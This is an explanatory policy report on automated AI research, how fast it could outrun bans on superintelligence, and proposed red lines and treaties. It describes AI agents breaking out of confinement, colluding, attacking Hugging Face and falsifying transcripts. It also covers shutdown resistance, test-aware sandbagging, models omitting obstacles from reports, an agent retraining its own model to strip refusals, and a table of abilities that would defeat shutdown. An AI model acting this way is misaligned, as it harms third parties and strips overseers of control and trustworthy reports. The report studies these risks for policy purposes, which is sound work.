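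They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From existing data, they estimate the response of software to research at 1 and the response of capability to software at about 6.5. So the loop sustains itself only if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8.

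Opus 4.8 is also 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies could not show that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

This calculation is very rough, as its authors admit. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. The figure comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, not from users of Opus 4.8. More importantly, an average over the whole period hides any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising. Chan and colleagues cite the same paper and conclude that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

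*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which derives a similar threshold, points out that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Capability can also grow quickly because developers buy more chips.

### A test on two unpublished papers

Most tests of AI research ask an agent to improve a number, such as the speed of a program. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no such number. They used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model usually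 handles.

Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 worth of access to Anthropic's models, extra computing power for experiments and free use of the web. It could send drafts to AI reviewers. The original authors then graded its papers from 1 to 6, as if reviewing them for the conference. The persona paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. One reviewer called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand".

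The agents did all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced finished manuscripts. Their early ideas resembled those of the human authors, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests, all within the first ten hours, and never started over. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When the AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

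Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. However, it found a suitable real-world dataset, whereas Opus had relied mainly on artificial ones.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, were on the core team, and the paper discloses that some team members were known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews but withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for the table question because the human paper on it was not yet public, so outsiders can fully check only the persona run. Stronger models have since appeared,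 though Chan and colleagues note that even GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

The result still matters for the loop, because tasks like deciding when to abandon an idea could stay with people while the rest of the research speeds up. That would fit METR's finding that people still direct the research at Anthropic. But as Kirgis and colleagues concede, nobody outside the companies knows how much of AI progress depends on open-ended questions. If most of it comes from improving well-defined metrics, agents like these may already be good enough to do a large part of it.

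### How the loop could defeat a ban

An AI system could do all of AI research without being superintelligent, so a company could own millions of copies and still be well below a limit set at superintelligence.

Much then depends on how long it takes to get from the first fully automated researcher to superintelligence. Suppose this would take three years of software progress at today's pace. With the numbers that Chan and colleagues use, the loop would get there in about 17 months. If it would take ten years at today's pace, the loop would need about 19 months. So believing that superintelligence is much further away would add only about two months to the estimate.

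The 19-month figure isn't a literal forecast, because the model assumes that progress keeps accelerating without end, but the shape of the curve is instructive. In the first year after full automation, the loop would deliver about 17 months' worth of progress, which an outsider could easily mistake for a good year of ordinary research. In the next six months, it would deliver more than two and a half years' worth. A government that waited for unmistakable signs would have a few months left to act.

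Governments rarely act so quickly. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. A treaty among rivals could well take longer. If a ban were already law, with inspectors in place, governments would only need to detect a violation, decide how to respond and enforce the ban. They might do that within a few months if the developer cooperated.

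Even if *r* is 1 or less, a temporary acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", could carry a developer past the limit if it came at the wrong time. In the example with *r* = 0.7, progress slows down. Suppose that millions of new researchers make it ten times faster on the day research becomes fully automated. (The tenfold jump is invented.) The first doubling of software then takes 18 days instead of six months. Each later doubling takes longer, and by the eighth, progress has almost returned to its old pace. But the eight doublings would take about 17 months, compared with four years at the old pace.

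The best reason to doubt this is that software which improves AI research may not improve everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with finding better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities, at least in the near term. AI could improve quickly in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the work, and slowly in areas such as medicine or negotiation, where the work can only be tested by real-world results. Superintelligence, which must beat people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would then still be some way off, and a ban set at that level would have more time to take effect. But they also warn that a narrow system might discover methods that lead to broader progress, such as a way for models to learn efficiently from very few examples.

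### Would safety research keep pace?

Faster research might be less worrying if safety research sped up just as much. OpenAI based a 2023 plan on this hope. The plan called for "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" running on vast amounts of compute. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that AI could speed up safety research and help society adapt. They cite agents at Anthropic that have already found better solutions to a safety problem than human experts did. The problem was how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves.

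Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, expects automated research to advance capabilities much more than safety. Capability research produces scores, such as whether a program passes its tests, and developers can train agents directly on them. Lermen reports that the best models solved about 20% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark when it came out in August 2024, and that several solved more than 85% by early 2026. No comparable score exists for whether a system is honest or would let people correct it, and researchers still disagree about what some of these properties mean.

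Testing may also get harder as models improve, because a model that recognises a test can behave well during it. Lermen cites Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 1% of transcripts, the model wrote that it might be in a test, but when researchers examined its internal workings, they found signs of such awareness in 29%.

People would struggle to check the research themselves. Lermen calculates that 10,000 automated researchers could write about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people reading full time could get through about 100 million words. Other AI systems would have to summarise the rest, and people could trust the summaries only if those systems were already aligned.

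The Anthropic experiment shows that agents can make progress on a real safety problem, but that problem came with an automatic score, which Lermen says most alignment research lacks. In the two rejected papers, too, the agents were good at engineering but bad at judging whether a result meant anything, and alignment research needs a lot of that judgment. Neither Lermen nor Chan and colleagues have measured how much either kind of research would speed up, so the size of the gap is a guess. If people still had to do a fifth of alignment work, because nobody would accept an AI system's assurance that AI systems are trustworthy, alignment research could go at most five times as fast.

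Even if safety research kept pace with capabilities, a government that still wanted a ban would have no more time to impose it. The resulting systems would be less dangerous, though, and someone confident of that might see less need for a ban.

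## When could AI systems resist being stopped?

An order to stop an AI system works only if someone can carry it out, however much time the government has. Whether anyone can depends on what people must do to stop the system and how well the system can prevent them.

### What stopping a system requires

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and it does nothing unless computers are running it. To stop it, people have to know which computers those are, shut it down on all of them, and keep it from coming back. Inside an AI company this is normally trivial, because the company controls the computers and an engineer can end the run. Even if people still want to stop a system that they have come to depend on, several abilities would make it harder:

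| What people need to do | What would defeat it | Who does this already |
|---|---|---|
| Know where the system runs | Escaping notice | Embezzlers who keep false accounts for years |
| Shut it down there | Copying itself to other people's machines; obtaining money, computing power or passwords | Criminals who run networks of hijacked computers |
| Prevent its return | Leaving copies behind; influencing the training of its successors | Computer worms that reinfect cleaned machines; founders who choose and train their heirs |

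None of these abilities requires superintelligence. The worm Conficker, which had no intelligence at all, infected millions of computers after it appeared in 2008, and an international group of security experts never completely got rid of it. An AI system would only have to outdo the people guarding it at a few tasks, and it could be poor at everything else.

A worm fits on any laptop, but each of today's largest models takes up hundreds of gigabytes or more and needs a server with several expensive chips to run at a useful speed. The server's owner would probably notice losing the use of it. A smaller model could hide more easily, but it would be worse at earning money, breaking into other machines and avoiding detection.

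### Ability and inclination

An AI system might be able to resist being stopped and never do so, just as most bank clerks could steal from their employer and never do. It might also try to resist and fail, like a bank robber who gets caught.

To test whether a system is able to resist being stopped, testers might tell it to copy itself to another machine inside a closed test network, give it some help, and see how far it gets. To test whether it is inclined to resist, they give it an unrelated job, leave it a way to get around a limit, and see whether it does.

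A rule could limit either a system's ability to resist being stopped or its inclination to do so. A limit on ability would forbid any system that could resist, however well it had behaved so far. It would also forbid many useful products, because skills that customers pay for, such as managing servers and finding flaws in software, could also help a system resist. A limit on inclination would allow those products, but regulators would have to trust that a system that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere.

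A model that recognises it is being tested can distort the results by underperforming on tests of ability or behaving well on tests of inclination. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz suspects that the new model underperformed on some tests of biological knowledge, because OpenAI found little progress there while one outside evaluator found a lot. Different test questions could also explain the gap.

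Tests of inclination can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose testers watch 1,000 runs and the system never resists. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. If a company then launched 20,000 agents, up to about 60 of them could resist. These numbers are invented, but companies do now launch agents by the tens of thousands.

### Tests of self-replication

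The best-known measurements of ability come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It broke self-replication (a system copying itself and keeping the copy running) into smaller tasks, such as obtaining computing power. In controlled settings, the best models' success rate on these tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The institute cautioned that success at simplified tasks does not mean a model could replicate itself in the real world.

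The increase matters because the chances of success multiply across steps. Suppose a system needed to complete four steps, each equally likely to succeed, and any failure ended the attempt. Raising the chance of success per step from 5% to 60% would raise the chance of completing all four from about six in a million to about 13%.

This estimate could be much too high. A model could average 60% by doing most tasks easily but always failing one that replication requires, such as passing an identity check, and its chance of replicating would then be zero. People also monitor real computers for intruders. But a real system might be able to retry a failed step many times.

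Later evidence comes mostly from systems that got past their restrictions while doing other tasks. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes between breaking into someone else's computers, breaking out of a confined environment, escaping fully, and infiltrating an organisation as an insider. In October 2026, he wrote that the first two had happened and the other two were still hypothetical, though "perhaps nearby".

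### Tests of shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that their machine was about to shut down. In 100 runs where the instructions told OpenAI's o3 to allow the shutdown, it prevented it 7 times. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. This suggests the model was confused about which instruction mattered more, and gives little support to the idea that it was trying to survive. Confusion could still be dangerous in a more capable system, since people don't always give clear orders in an emergency.

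In 2026 OpenAI built a test for a related inclination, measuring how often a model compromises the computers around it while working on a hacking exercise. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT's users get. Someone who ran the same model without those instructions might see the higher rate, so a limit on inclination would have to specify the setup as well as the model.

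### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI built that test after a real breach in July 2026, when its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and the three spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened.

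OpenAI had been measuring how well several of its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks that each required breaking into a piece of software through one particular flaw. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, without the internet. To measure the models' full ability, it had left out some of the safeguards that its public products have.

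Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored. They gained control of servers there, but the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with tests of this kind, according to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The attack did not improve their scores. Many already had the answers they needed but continued because they wrongly assumed that the scoring would also check how they had got them.

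OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet during training in late May. On 5 July, after agents overloaded and crashed a software service they all used, the security team opened an incident, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also deleted the agents' message board, but the people in charge did not understand what the board had been for, so they did not prevent its return. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had set up another board.

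Nobody at OpenAI halted the attack on Hugging Face. It had faded by the end of 13 July, partly because many agents' runs had ended, including those of every coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and partly because the agents had found little that helped them cheat. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a cluster of research computers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI began investigating and ending the runs only on 19 July, after a security alert. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen passwords and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July and locked away the weights of the main model.

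### How much does the incident show?

OpenAI was able to stop the agents by ending their runs, which were on its own computers. The agents also showed little sign of trying to preserve themselves. In experiments meant to help the other agents cheat, some risked their own runs, and a number of them crashed or quit. The incident is therefore evidence that AI systems will go past their limits to finish a task, but not that they will try to keep themselves running. However, a system determined to finish its task might resist a shutdown simply because it would interrupt the task.

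The delay is more worrying than how the incident ended. OpenAI's alert came eleven days after the agents' first message on the rebuilt board, and more than seven weeks after an OpenAI team had first seen similar behaviour. Almost all of that time went on noticing and understanding the problem. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which it had not switched on for these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI worked on its monitors after the incident and with it in mind, and a future incident may look different. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

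Sceptics can reasonably regard all this as a badly run test. OpenAI gave agents tasks they could not complete, rarely rewarded them for giving up, left out its usual safeguards and relied on software with unknown flaws. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of the lab, and asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI. On that view, the remedy is ordinary security and law.

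Good security would have helped a lot, but Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that researchers doubt better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents. Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports, citing the UK AI Security Institute, that an Anthropic agent created fake identities during an unusually permissive test and tried to get a real developer to approve malicious code. No harm is known to have followed.

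The agents' behaviour also depended on what other agents did, which a test of one agent on its own would not have shown. Some saw what the others were doing, judged it unethical and left. One agent stopped because it doubted it was allowed to attack Hugging Face, then resumed after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Of the 533 agents active on the board around the height of the attack, over 90% soon joined in.

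The investigators did not set out to determine whether the agents would have done anything more harmful. The record was so large that they had to rely on AI to read it, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They say they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggested that these were meant to fool the scoring software, not people. In a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

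### Losing control without an escape

The agents in July had to break through several barriers. An AI system that does research inside a company might not need to, because the company gives it access to code, training data and models. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, compare this to an insider's access and warn that a compromised research agent could subtly influence future AI systems.

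If AI systems help with AI research, an unwanted trait could remain after the system that had it is deleted. Suppose an AI system helps train its successor and passes on a trait that its developers don't want. They know where the old system runs and can switch it off and delete it, but the new system would still have the trait. This could happen without any system being copied outside the developers' own computers.

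An AI system could pass on its flaws to its successor without planning to. If it had learned to exaggerate its successes, and its developers let it choose training examples for the next model, it might favour examples that exaggerate too. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model released with it were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Research managers who rely on such reports could make poor decisions about the next model even without sabotage.

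In November 2026 OpenAI described two threats of this kind when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model with a High rating for self-improvement. First, a model could corrupt research that later decisions depend on, for instance by distorting test results or training data. OpenAI notes that such contributions could look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but would make future models less safe if they got past the checks. Second, research agents could gain access to credentials or model weights and use them without authorisation, which is closer to an escape.

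*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes a small demonstration in controlled experiments. A coding agent assigned routine maintenance on a piece of software retrained and replaced the AI model behind it, which would also run future copies of the agent. Nobody had told it to train or replace anything. Irregular also showed that such retraining can remove a model's learned refusals. However, the agent had access to the weights, the training tools and a way to install the result, and a large AI company would presumably not let one agent replace its main model unchecked.

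People still direct AI research, and Sarma and colleagues note that no AI system disclosed so far designs its own successors. If people found a problem in a new model, they could return to an earlier version and retrain it. But Chan and colleagues point out that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and expertise to find such problems. If the checks are also automated, the system could influence them.

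A loss of control inside a company would also be harder to notice than a breach of another company's systems. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, but corrupted research has no outside victim to report it.

### Which line would come first?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems became able to break out of confinement before they could do open-ended research. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but when Kirgis and colleagues gave it an unanswered research question, it made most of the mistakes that had earned Claude Opus 4.8 a clear rejection. This order is useful to know when designing a rule meant to take effect before either ability is complete.

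But breaking out for a few days is much easier than staying out. Nobody was looking for the agents in July, and OpenAI was paying for their computers. To resist people who were actively trying to stop it, a system would have to find its own computing power and keep it for months. Chan and colleagues think that more capable systems might form lasting networks outside their operators' control. Doing so could require more skill than automating AI research does, so the order might be reversed, with full automation of AI research coming before the full ability to resist being stopped.

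If lasting resistance comes before automated research, a limit on automated research would be too high, because a system that was a mediocre scientist could already be impossible to stop. To prevent this, a rule would have to require containment tests before a company uses a model internally. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the July attack, so a rule that applied only to public releases would have missed it.

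If AI research is automated before systems can resist being stopped, a rule against escape would not be triggered while obedient systems sped up the research. Those systems could then produce a successor able to resist, when research was moving too fast for anyone to examine each new model carefully. The systems' influence on their successors makes this order more worrying, because people could begin to lose control as soon as they stopped checking the research.

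Developers can also do more to delay the point at which AI systems could resist being stopped than the point at which AI automates AI research. People's ability to stop a model depends partly on the company's security, so a rule about resistance would let a company keep improving its models as long as its security improved too. That makes the rule easier to accept, but inspectors would have to test again whenever the model or the security changed. Companies could not get around a limit on automated research this way, because better security does not change how much of the research AI does.

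A rule could apply to whichever ability came first, so nobody would have to predict the order. It would still need a threshold for resistance. If the threshold is breaking out of a test environment, AI systems crossed it in 2026, and people could still stop them. If the threshold is resistance that people can't overcome, it would be too late to act by the time an inspector found that a system had crossed it.

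## Where do proposed bans and red lines place the earlier line?

In March 2024 a group of leading AI scientists met in Beijing and drew up a short list of things no AI system should be able to do. The first item covers automated AI research and some of the abilities a system would need to resist being stopped. Others have since reworded that item or proposed limits on computing power and research instead. Small differences in wording determine which laboratories would be breaking the rule today.

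### Limits on what a system can do

The Beijing meeting was one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its participants included Bengio, Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The line also covers creating a new system of similar or greater ability, so a model that trained its successor would cross it even if it left itself unchanged.

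The word "able" makes this a limit on whether a system can improve without approval. A model that could do all of AI research might be allowed if it had no way to start until somebody gave it permission. Whether a system crosses the line then depends partly on the company's access controls.

"Assistance" means more than permission, because a manager who only signs a form approves the work but does not help with it. If people had to do a real part of the research, they would limit its speed. The signatories did not say how large that part should be.

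Another of the Beijing red lines forbids systems able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative in July 2026. Whether they crossed this line depends on how serious the harm was and on whether "able" includes harm they could have done but didn't, and nobody is responsible for deciding.

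In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, do not endorse any specific line and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. This probably made the Call easier to sign, but it means the Call does not specify where the earlier line should be.

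One example the organisers give would prohibit systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This is close to the Beijing wording, but it allows small improvements and doesn't require human assistance. If AI did all of a company's research and a manager authorised each step, the company would comply with this rule but break the Beijing one. OpenAI could therefore carry out its plan to automate AI research and still comply.

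Another example of a red line would prohibit systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost". OpenAI apparently would have complied with this rule throughout July, because it could end its agents' runs at any time. It took so long to end them only because it did not know that it needed to.

In the Call's first six months, the organisers held six workshops and talked to diplomats from more than 20 countries. They report that the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop. These included loss of control, cyberattacks and children's safety, but not automated AI research. A diplomat could easily treat resistance to being stopped as a form of loss of control, but a red line at automated research would need a separate argument.

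### Limits on computing power and research

Other proposals limit what goes into an AI system. In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that governments should "Close the Gates to AGI and Superintelligence". AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, but Aguirre uses it for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would welcome powerful tools that lack one of the three.

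As a practical limit, Aguirre suggests a cap of 10^27 operations (single steps of arithmetic) for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. The cap on running matters for automated research because the loop depends on running very many copies of a model, or very fast ones. Without the caps, Aguirre's definition could miss a system that was excellent at AI research but poor at everything else, since it would not be general.

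The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty with notes on each article. Member countries would promise not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The wording is broad because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. In a shorter version published in 2026, Scher and colleagues explain that they want to halt progress before any system could automate AI research.

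They would have preferred to limit what trained systems can do. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use computing power as a stand-in:

- Countries would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that, so the cap lies below what companies had already built.
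- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.

Anyone who owned more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An unmonitored cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24, which would slow anyone trying to cheat.

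A cap on computing power gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after four years a developer at the 10^24 cap could train a model that would take about 80 times as much computing today. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and better methods would close that gap in a little over six years. A single idea can also cause a large drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

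Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too. Their draft covers work on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training models across scattered computers, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the draft. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but without the ban the cap would slowly stop working.

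### Who decides, and what follows a breach?

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who decides | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing statement | Systems able to copy or improve themselves without human approval and assistance | National regulators, whose rules face an international audit | Countries with inadequate rules lose access to global markets |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Left to negotiation | Governments, possibly with an international inspectorate | Severe penalties under national law |
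| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | Training and running AI above fixed amounts of computing | Governments, at first nationally and then by agreement | Legal liability for developers, and controls built into chips |
| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | The United States and China, with a technical body | Sanctions, surrender of chips and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack |

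The Beijing statement would require developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* later extended this to systems that companies "develop or deploy", so a model used only inside a company would be covered. This is hard to demonstrate, because rare failures may not appear in a thousand test runs, and nobody knows how to prove mathematically that a large model lacks an ability. Depending on how much evidence regulators demanded, they could ban almost any advanced model or approve one after a few reassuring tests.

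The MIRI draft has the fastest procedure. If one member suspected another of a violation, the suspected country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council called for an inspection, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council has to agree unanimously, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres.

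Any member with credible evidence would still have the right to act by itself. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, or there was no time for them, it could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the building, and the other members would have agreed in advance not to retaliate. This threat might be believable against a small country, but a promise not to retaliate is much less reliable between two nuclear powers, and each might doubt that the other would carry out the threat.

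### One laboratory under three kinds of limit

Suppose a laboratory called Fenwick has just finished a model that could do all of AI research. Fenwick uses it to answer customers' tax questions, and people still do all the company's research. The three kinds of limit would apply to Fenwick very differently.

Under a limit on ability, nobody may have a system that can automate AI research. Fenwick is already in breach and would have to delete the model or somehow remove the skill. It may not have known that it would break the rule, because it could only test the model's abilities during or after training. Its customers would also lose a good tax adviser, although nobody has done anything dangerous. But the rule protects against Fenwick changing its mind, and against a thief who would immediately use the model for research.

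If the limit is on activity, so that nobody may *use* a system to automate AI research, Fenwick is complying. It could stop complying in an afternoon by giving the model different instructions, and inspectors would find the change hard to notice. Scher and colleagues explain that, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent large training runs and still leave customers with a working service. But slow cables couldn't stop a model from inventing a better training method while letting it answer tax questions, because both involve running a finished model.

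A limit on inputs applies to what Fenwick used to build the model, regardless of what the model can do. Fenwick broke the rule if it exceeded the cap after the limit took effect, even if the model turned out to be useless, but it may keep a model it trained earlier. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above MIRI's cap, and anyone can download many of them, so the draft allows their continued use but limits further training of them to 10^23 operations.

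Under the MIRI draft, Fenwick could keep an existing automated researcher and run it for customers. Using it to develop better training methods would be prohibited research, but inspectors might not be able to tell. The cap would still stop Fenwick from training a large successor. How much that helps depends on whether useful experiments have to be large, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle with their data. If experiments must be large, the cap would stall the loop. If small ones are enough, the model could work on runs below 10^22 operations, which need no permission, until it found a way to build something dangerous within the cap.

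Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their framework focuses on training, and they write that once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people run it, which is more invasive. In their 2025 notes, they judged it not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. Anthropic has since said that Claude leads a quarter of its research and development, which makes that judgment harder to defend. Each year without an agreement, companies build more capable models that the draft would let them keep.

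A limit on inputs is the easiest to enforce because an inspector can count chips and operations more easily than skills or intentions. But it also forbids much harmless work and can miss a small but capable model. A limit on ability tracks the danger most closely, but it depends on tests that a model might recognise and fail on purpose. A limit on activity interferes least with harmless work, but for automated research it leaves the shortest time to respond, since a violation can begin before any outsider has a reason to look.

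### How much help is too much?

Developers already use AI to write code, produce training data and grade other models' answers. A researcher in an interview study described below pointed out that even a compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run, uses a little intelligence to improve other software. Banning all use of AI to improve AI would shut down the industry, which few supporters of a ban want, so a ban has to specify how much AI help is allowed.

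*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines most of a company's research and engineering as automated by AI agents once losing the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. Counting lines of code would be simple, but it would give little information about who directs the work.

If output is proportional to staff, losing half the staff halves output. If AI makes everyone *k* times as productive, giving it up would reduce output by a share of 1 − 1/*k*, which is more than half when *k* is above 2. So the test is roughly whether AI has doubled productivity. Taken at face value, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would put the company past the threshold while people still choose the research questions. But that figure is probably too high, and no company will lay off half its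 researchers to test the comparison directly.

A threshold like this can be used to determine when a company has to act, but not whether the people involved are still in charge, which the phrase "human approval" is meant to ensure.

Suppose Fenwick automates its research, and its systems propose 300 experiments a day. If one employee has to approve them all in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each. She reads a summary written by another AI system, sees nothing alarming and clicks "approve". Every experiment then has explicit human approval, even though nobody at Fenwick understands what the company is doing. Clymer and colleagues concede that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear".

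A stricter rule could limit how many approvals one person gives in a day, or require the reviewer to explain the experiment to an inspector without help from an AI. A rule could also cover fewer, larger decisions, such as whether to train a successor, and leave small experiments alone. Each of these would slow the research, so companies would press for exceptions. One interviewed researcher, a professor, expected that once people become the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means".

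The Beijing wording also leaves open whose approval is needed, so approval from Fenwick's own chief executive would satisfy it. Even with a perfect understanding of everything involved, she would approve if she wanted to automate research before her competitors did. The clause is useful against an AI system that starts improving itself unasked, but it does little about a company that wants an intelligence explosion. To restrain such a company, the approval would have to come from someone outside it who could refuse without serious consequences for themselves.

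### Safeguards instead of a ban

Clymer and colleagues wrote their paper after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. The authors come from both Western and Chinese institutions, including Redwood Research, Fudan University and Tsinghua University. They would let automated research go ahead if developers had four safeguards in place:

1. Developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when AI does the work.
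2. They have reliable tools to detect AI agents inside the company that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting training runs without permission.
3. They quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that comes out of AI-accelerated research.
4. Their security is good enough to stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing critical software.

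The first two should be ready by the time agents automate most research and engineering. The others can wait until agents could dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic abilities, such as designing new weapons of mass destruction. The paper defines a dramatic speed-up as reaching such abilities within about a year, with only a handful of people helping and less than 100 times the computing that leading developers use for training. The authors think this may never happen. They call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a company that reached one unprepared would not have to stop.

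OpenAI's slowness to notice what its agents were doing in July 2026 is a good argument for the second safeguard.

Clymer and colleagues want developers to "fully understand" the details, and not to rely on AI systems to judge the safety evidence unless there is a compelling reason to trust those systems. If developers took this first safeguard seriously, research could go no faster than people could follow it. A company racing its competitors would be tempted to settle for a looser standard of understanding, and the paper does not provide for anyone to check whether it had met the original one.

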